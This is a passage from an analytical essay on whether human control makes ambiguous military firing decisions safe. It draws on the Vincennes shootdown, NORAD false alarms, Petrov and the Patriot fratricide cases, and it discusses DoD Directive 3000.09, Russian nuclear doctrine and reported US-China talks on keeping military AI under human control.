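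Rogers had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship hadn't detected any radar signals from it. While he waited, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking them, although the adviser's own console showed the aircraft climbing. The adviser later said that these were reliable people and there was no reason to doubt them. Rogers fired when the aircraft was ten miles away, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

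Two medical officers who advised the investigators called the petty officer's error "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is already sure that an attack is coming may distort new information to fit that belief. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the crew accepted each other's wrong answer and overlooked the machine's correct data.

A second approval didn't help. Rogers asked the admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf for permission to fire, and the admiral agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The admiral had no live data link to the Vincennes, so he couldn't check its report that the aircraft was an F-14. He was approving a summary, as an analyst does when they see only the software's description of an alert.

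The captain of another ship, USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it wasn't heading closely enough towards the Sides and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of the crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and telling a senior officer, who didn't remember hearing this. The captain's decision was easier because the Sides wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at it. Still, the crew's judgments show that the available evidence could support the right conclusion.

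### Would the machine have done better?

The investigators wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's system, he "might not have engaged". Their superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked the ship.

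If Crist was right, a glance at the adviser's screen could have saved 290 people. But Crowe's view implies that accurate data might have changed nothing, because the captain was ready to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and didn't answer. Software following the same rule would also have shot down the airliner. The case is therefore strong evidence that human control doesn't make ambiguous decisions safe, but weak evidence that a machine should have made this one.

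The captain also had reasons to fear waiting. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the Navy told commanders that they didn't have to be shot at before responding. Intelligence had also warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July. The great harm a missed attack could do lowers the threshold for acting. But a captain who thinks mainly about the ship may give too little weight to the possibility that the aircraft is an airliner, much as the retailer's figures at first left out its customers' losses.

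The investigators recommended adding an altitude display to the large screen and training crews with simulated airliners as well as attackers. Crowe added that senior officers should confirm important reports, particularly those that arrive just before a captain fires. Nobody was punished. Crist had issued the adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. The Navy's parent department was judging its own personnel and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder, so its findings about blame deserve more caution than the ship's data.

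The table compares the cases.

| Case | Evidence available | Time | Who could decide | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | A realistic simulated attack; radars saw nothing | Dismissed in three to six minutes | Officers could raise readiness; a nuclear attack needed senior leaders | Training data in the live system | Fighters took off |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Changing numbers; sensors saw nothing | Dismissed within minutes | The same | A failed chip | Bomber crews started engines twice |
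| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five reported launches from one new satellite system | About 15 minutes before radar could help | Petrov could assess the alarm; only leaders could order a launch | Probably reflected sunlight | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| Patriot, 2003 | A missile symbol; no identification reply from the Tornado | About one minute for the Tornado | The crew, under rules for self-defence | Software misclassified two aircraft and crews fired | Three airmen died |
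| Vincennes, 1988 | Data showed a climb; crew reported a diving F-14 | 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning | The captain, with an admiral's agreement | People misidentified the aircraft and misreported its height | 290 people died |

Having more time partly explains the better outcomes, but the Vincennes crew had about as long as NORAD's officers may have needed in 1979. NORAD's officers also had a second source of evidence and used it. The Vincennes had accurate data on several consoles, but nobody used it to correct the captain's understanding of the situation. The Patriot crew had almost nothing to compare the symbol with.

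### Why surviving is weak evidence

Time reported that after the June alarms, Brown assured Carter there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater also credit people with correcting the machines. People did correct them, but in too few cases to show how reliably they do it.

Four alarms led to a second-stage conference in 1979 and 1980, and the participants judged all four correctly. By the same arithmetic as for tests of security software, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Counting all 147 first-stage conferences lowers the limit to about 2%, which would still allow two failures a year at the rate those conferences were happening. Most of the 147 were probably easy cases, so they provide little evidence of how well people judge hard ones.

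The record of false alarms is also selective. If one had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it, so anyone looking back will find that these alarms ended without a war, whether the officers were skilled or lucky. Less dramatic successes are missing too. If another Soviet officer once confirmed a false alarm and the next command centre quietly corrected it, that story would be much less likely to reach the newspapers than Petrov's.

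Mistakes with conventional weapons leave survivors, data tapes and wreckage that investigators can study. The records include cases in which people had the authority to refuse and fired anyway. They don't give a failure rate, because investigators rarely examine cases in which crews correctly held their fire. But they show that people don't reliably notice when something is wrong, and the nuclear successes can't outweigh that evidence.

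The nuclear cases better support the design of the system around the officers, which let them compare independent sensors, take reversible steps first and leave the final decision to others. Petrov's good judgment mattered, but a safe system shouldn't depend on having someone like him on duty.

### Rules on human judgment

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

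The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. Patriot was doing similar work in 2003, so the review can be absent where people have the least time to think. The directive also requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can understand. Those requirements address the failures in Kuwait and on the Vincennes more directly than the phrase about human judgment does.

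On paper, Russia's nuclear rules have moved towards faster decisions. Since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision added large launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as permitting a launch based on warning data alone, but suspects that in practice Russia still prefers to wait for confirmation. Superiors may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake by a future officer in Petrov's position. In the 1980s, Soviet planners discussed going further with a system that could order retaliation automatically if the leadership was destroyed. Podvig says the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way.

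Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

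Even a written promise of human involvement would leave most of the problem unsolved. Rogers turned the firing key on the Vincennes, and a crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so both decisions would have complied with such a promise. A stricter agreement could require the person to have evidence from a source other than the one that raised the alarm. It would still need an exception for attacks that arrive before anyone can check a second source, and the two governments would have to agree on how narrow that exception should be.
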